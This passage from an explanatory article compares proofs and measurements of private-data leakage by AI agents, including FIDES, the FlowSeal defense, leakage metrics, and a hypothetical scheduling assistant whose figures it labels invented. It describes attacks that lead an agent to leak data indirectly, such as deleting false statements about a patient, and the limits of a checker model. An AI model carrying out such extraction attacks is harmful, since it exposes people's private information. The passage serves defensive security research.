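The proof for FIDES covers "explicit secrecy", which means private data can't reach a forbidden place by direct copying. It doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's choices, or from the timing and length of messages. For example, if an assistant looks up pharmacies only when its owner is ill, the search reveals the illness even if its text contains nothing private. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover the agent's choices, but found it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent that has read anything private from doing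 anything others can see.

### FlowSeal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) presents several attacks and a defense against them called FlowSeal. One attack shows why a filter for private words isn't enough. The attacker prepares a list of true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the attacker can tell which statements are true because they remain on the list.

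FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software outside the model tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. For everyone else, a separate language model that the attacker can't talk to compares the outgoing text with the private records and answers only "safe" or "blocked".

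The tests used 105 scenarios with three runs each. The table compares FlowSeal with a detailed prompt that tells the agent to verify identity and consent:

| | Prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Private items leaked, attacker asks the agent to fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Private items leaked, attacker asks the agent to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |
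| Private items delivered when their owner would consent | 66.6% | 32.7% |

With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the items leaked across all eight attacks. Its main drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the agent often failed to ask for permission when it should have shared information, so two-thirds of that information never arrived.

The paper proves that no text derived from a private record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The guarantee is therefore only as strong as that model's accuracy, which nobody has proved. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and the tools work as specified. It does not cover prompt injection or side channels such as network traffic.

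Two further results suggest that the proof doesn't describe the measured system completely. In one test, the checker answered "blocked" for every recipient who wasn't approved. Under the theorem, nothing should have leaked, but the measured leak rate was 1.3%. Either the judge raised false alarms or information leaked by a route the proof doesn't cover. In another test, the agent didn't receive the instructions that explain FlowSeal, and the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 8.8%, although the paper describes these instructions as not critical for security.

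The low leak rates are therefore results for the particular attacks tested, and the new attacks were designed to beat prompts rather than FlowSeal. The paper suggests that an attacker might do better by getting the agent to spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless.

Every proof about an agent has conditions like these, and it helps when developers list them. Eisenach and colleagues include a table showing what each of their theorems leaves open. For example, they prove that an agent's file tool can't name a path outside its own folders. But the theorem covers only the text of the path. A file inside those folders could be a link to somewhere else, so separate software checks for links while the agent runs. They also prove that the system issues no permission beyond what an agent was granted. They don't prove that an agent can't forge a permission, and rely on how they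 compile the software to prevent it.

### Five numbers compared

A measured lower bound on leakage, such as an audited ε, can be correct even if a better attacker could extract more. A proven upper bound applies to every attacker, but only if its assumptions hold.

| Number | What it bounds | Against whom | Main assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate, with a 95% upper limit | Share of runs that leak, for one set of scenarios | The attacks in the test | Scenarios drawn at random; judge's error rates known | A clearly higher rate in a new sample from the same set |
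| Estimated bits, from a decoder | Leakage from below, for the prior and requests tested | The tester's decoder, and any better one | Secrets drawn from a known prior; decoder tested on new data | A flaw in the test, such as test replies in the training data |
| Audited ε | ε from below | The auditor's attacker, and any better one | Canaries placed at random; confidence limits included | A flaw in the audit, or a correct proof of a smaller ε |
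| Proved ε (with its δ) | Effect of the protected data on the probability of any output, from above | Anyone, whatever they know or ask | Software matches the proof; the account includes every use of the data | An audited ε above the proved one |
| Output-size limit | Bits about any secret, from above | Anyone who sees only the outputs counted | The count includes silence, timing and number of messages | One more output that an observer can tell apart |

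### A report on a scheduling assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers requests for meetings with its owner. It knows the reason for each appointment in the calendar and a random six-digit access code for the owner's online meetings. In the tests, each appointment has one of 16 equally likely reasons. The assistant can reply in free text or from a fixed menu of four replies: accept, decline, suggest the following day, or ask for a shorter meeting. In menu mode, it sends exactly one reply to each request, one hour after receiving it, and nobody gets more than three replies. Every week, the assistant also gives colleagues a randomized answer about whether the owner is busy. All the numbers below are invented.

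| Evidence | Result | What it supports, at 95% confidence where sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 300 random scenarios without an attacker | No leak flagged by a judge that catches 90% of leaks | The assistant states a reason in at most 1.1% of such scenarios |
| Free text, decoder tested on 1,000 new emails | Right reason 19% of the time; chance is 6.25% | The emails leak at least 1.4 bits about the reason |
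| Free text, adaptive attacker, 40 conversations of up to 50 messages | Reason obtained in 6 | This attacker succeeds at least 6.7% of the time |
| Weekly busy signal | Proved ε of 0.5; audited ε of at least 0.46 | One signal changes anyone's odds on a fact about the calendar by at most a factor of 1.65 |
| Menu mode, up to three replies | 64 possible sequences | Three replies leak at most 6 bits |

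The first two rows are consistent because the assistant almost never states the reason, but its wording varies with the reason. Perhaps it apologizes more warmly for a funeral than for a haircut. The margin of error on the decoder's 19% has a lower limit of 17%, which is 2.7 times the chance that a blind guess is right, and log₂ 2.7 gives the 1.4 bits.

The 6-bit limit helps protect the access code, which holds 19.9 bits. After three replies, the chance of guessing the code is at most 64 in a million. The limit doesn't protect the reason, because a choice among 16 reasons holds only 4 bits, which two replies could reveal. The menu might not reveal the reason in practice. The tester could measure whether it does, but the result would apply only to the attacks tried.

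A company could truthfully advertise this assistant with "no leaks in 300 tests", and most readers would take that to mean that it keeps secrets. A claim that fits the evidence is longer:

In menu mode, someone who gets three replies can guess the access code with a probability of at most 64 in a million, whatever they ask. This assumes that the sending software works as designed, that the person sees only the replies, and that correspondents do not pool what they receive. We claim no such limit for the reasons behind appointments. In free-text mode, the assistant's emails reveal something about those reasons, and our attacker obtained the reason in 6 of 40 conversations. A better attacker may do so more often.

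The guarantee for the busy signal needs its own sentence because colleagues receive the signal every week. If the same fact affects four signals, the odds about that fact can change by a factor of at most 7.4, compared with at most 1.65 for one signal.

### Why a proved limit leaves the choice of disclosures open

An agent limited to disclosing one bit can still tell an employer whether its owner is pregnant. The same limit would stop it from giving an emergency doctor the owner's full list of allergies, which the doctor may need but which holds far more than one bit. Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is right depends partly on who receives it, and the number of bits is the same for every recipient.

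Labels depend on the recipient, but someone has to choose them. Costa and colleagues define an email's permitted readers as its sender and recipients. This default is reasonable, but it can block appropriate sharing and allow inappropriate sharing. For example, an assistant couldn't forward a clinic's letter to a new specialist at the patient's request, because the specialist wasn't among the original readers. And if a recruiter once copied a background check to the hiring manager by mistake, the label would allow the agent to send it to that manager again.

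Release policies can be more detailed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that controls what agents may release, refers to a scheme that sorts policies by what information may be released, who may release it, where and when. Those choices depend on what people owe one another, and a proof can only show that the software follows the policy it was given. The system also can't control information after it is delivered. If a tenant's agent sends a landlord proof of income on the understanding that it stays private, *Agent libOS* can check that it goes only to the landlord, but it can't stop the landlord from forwarding it.
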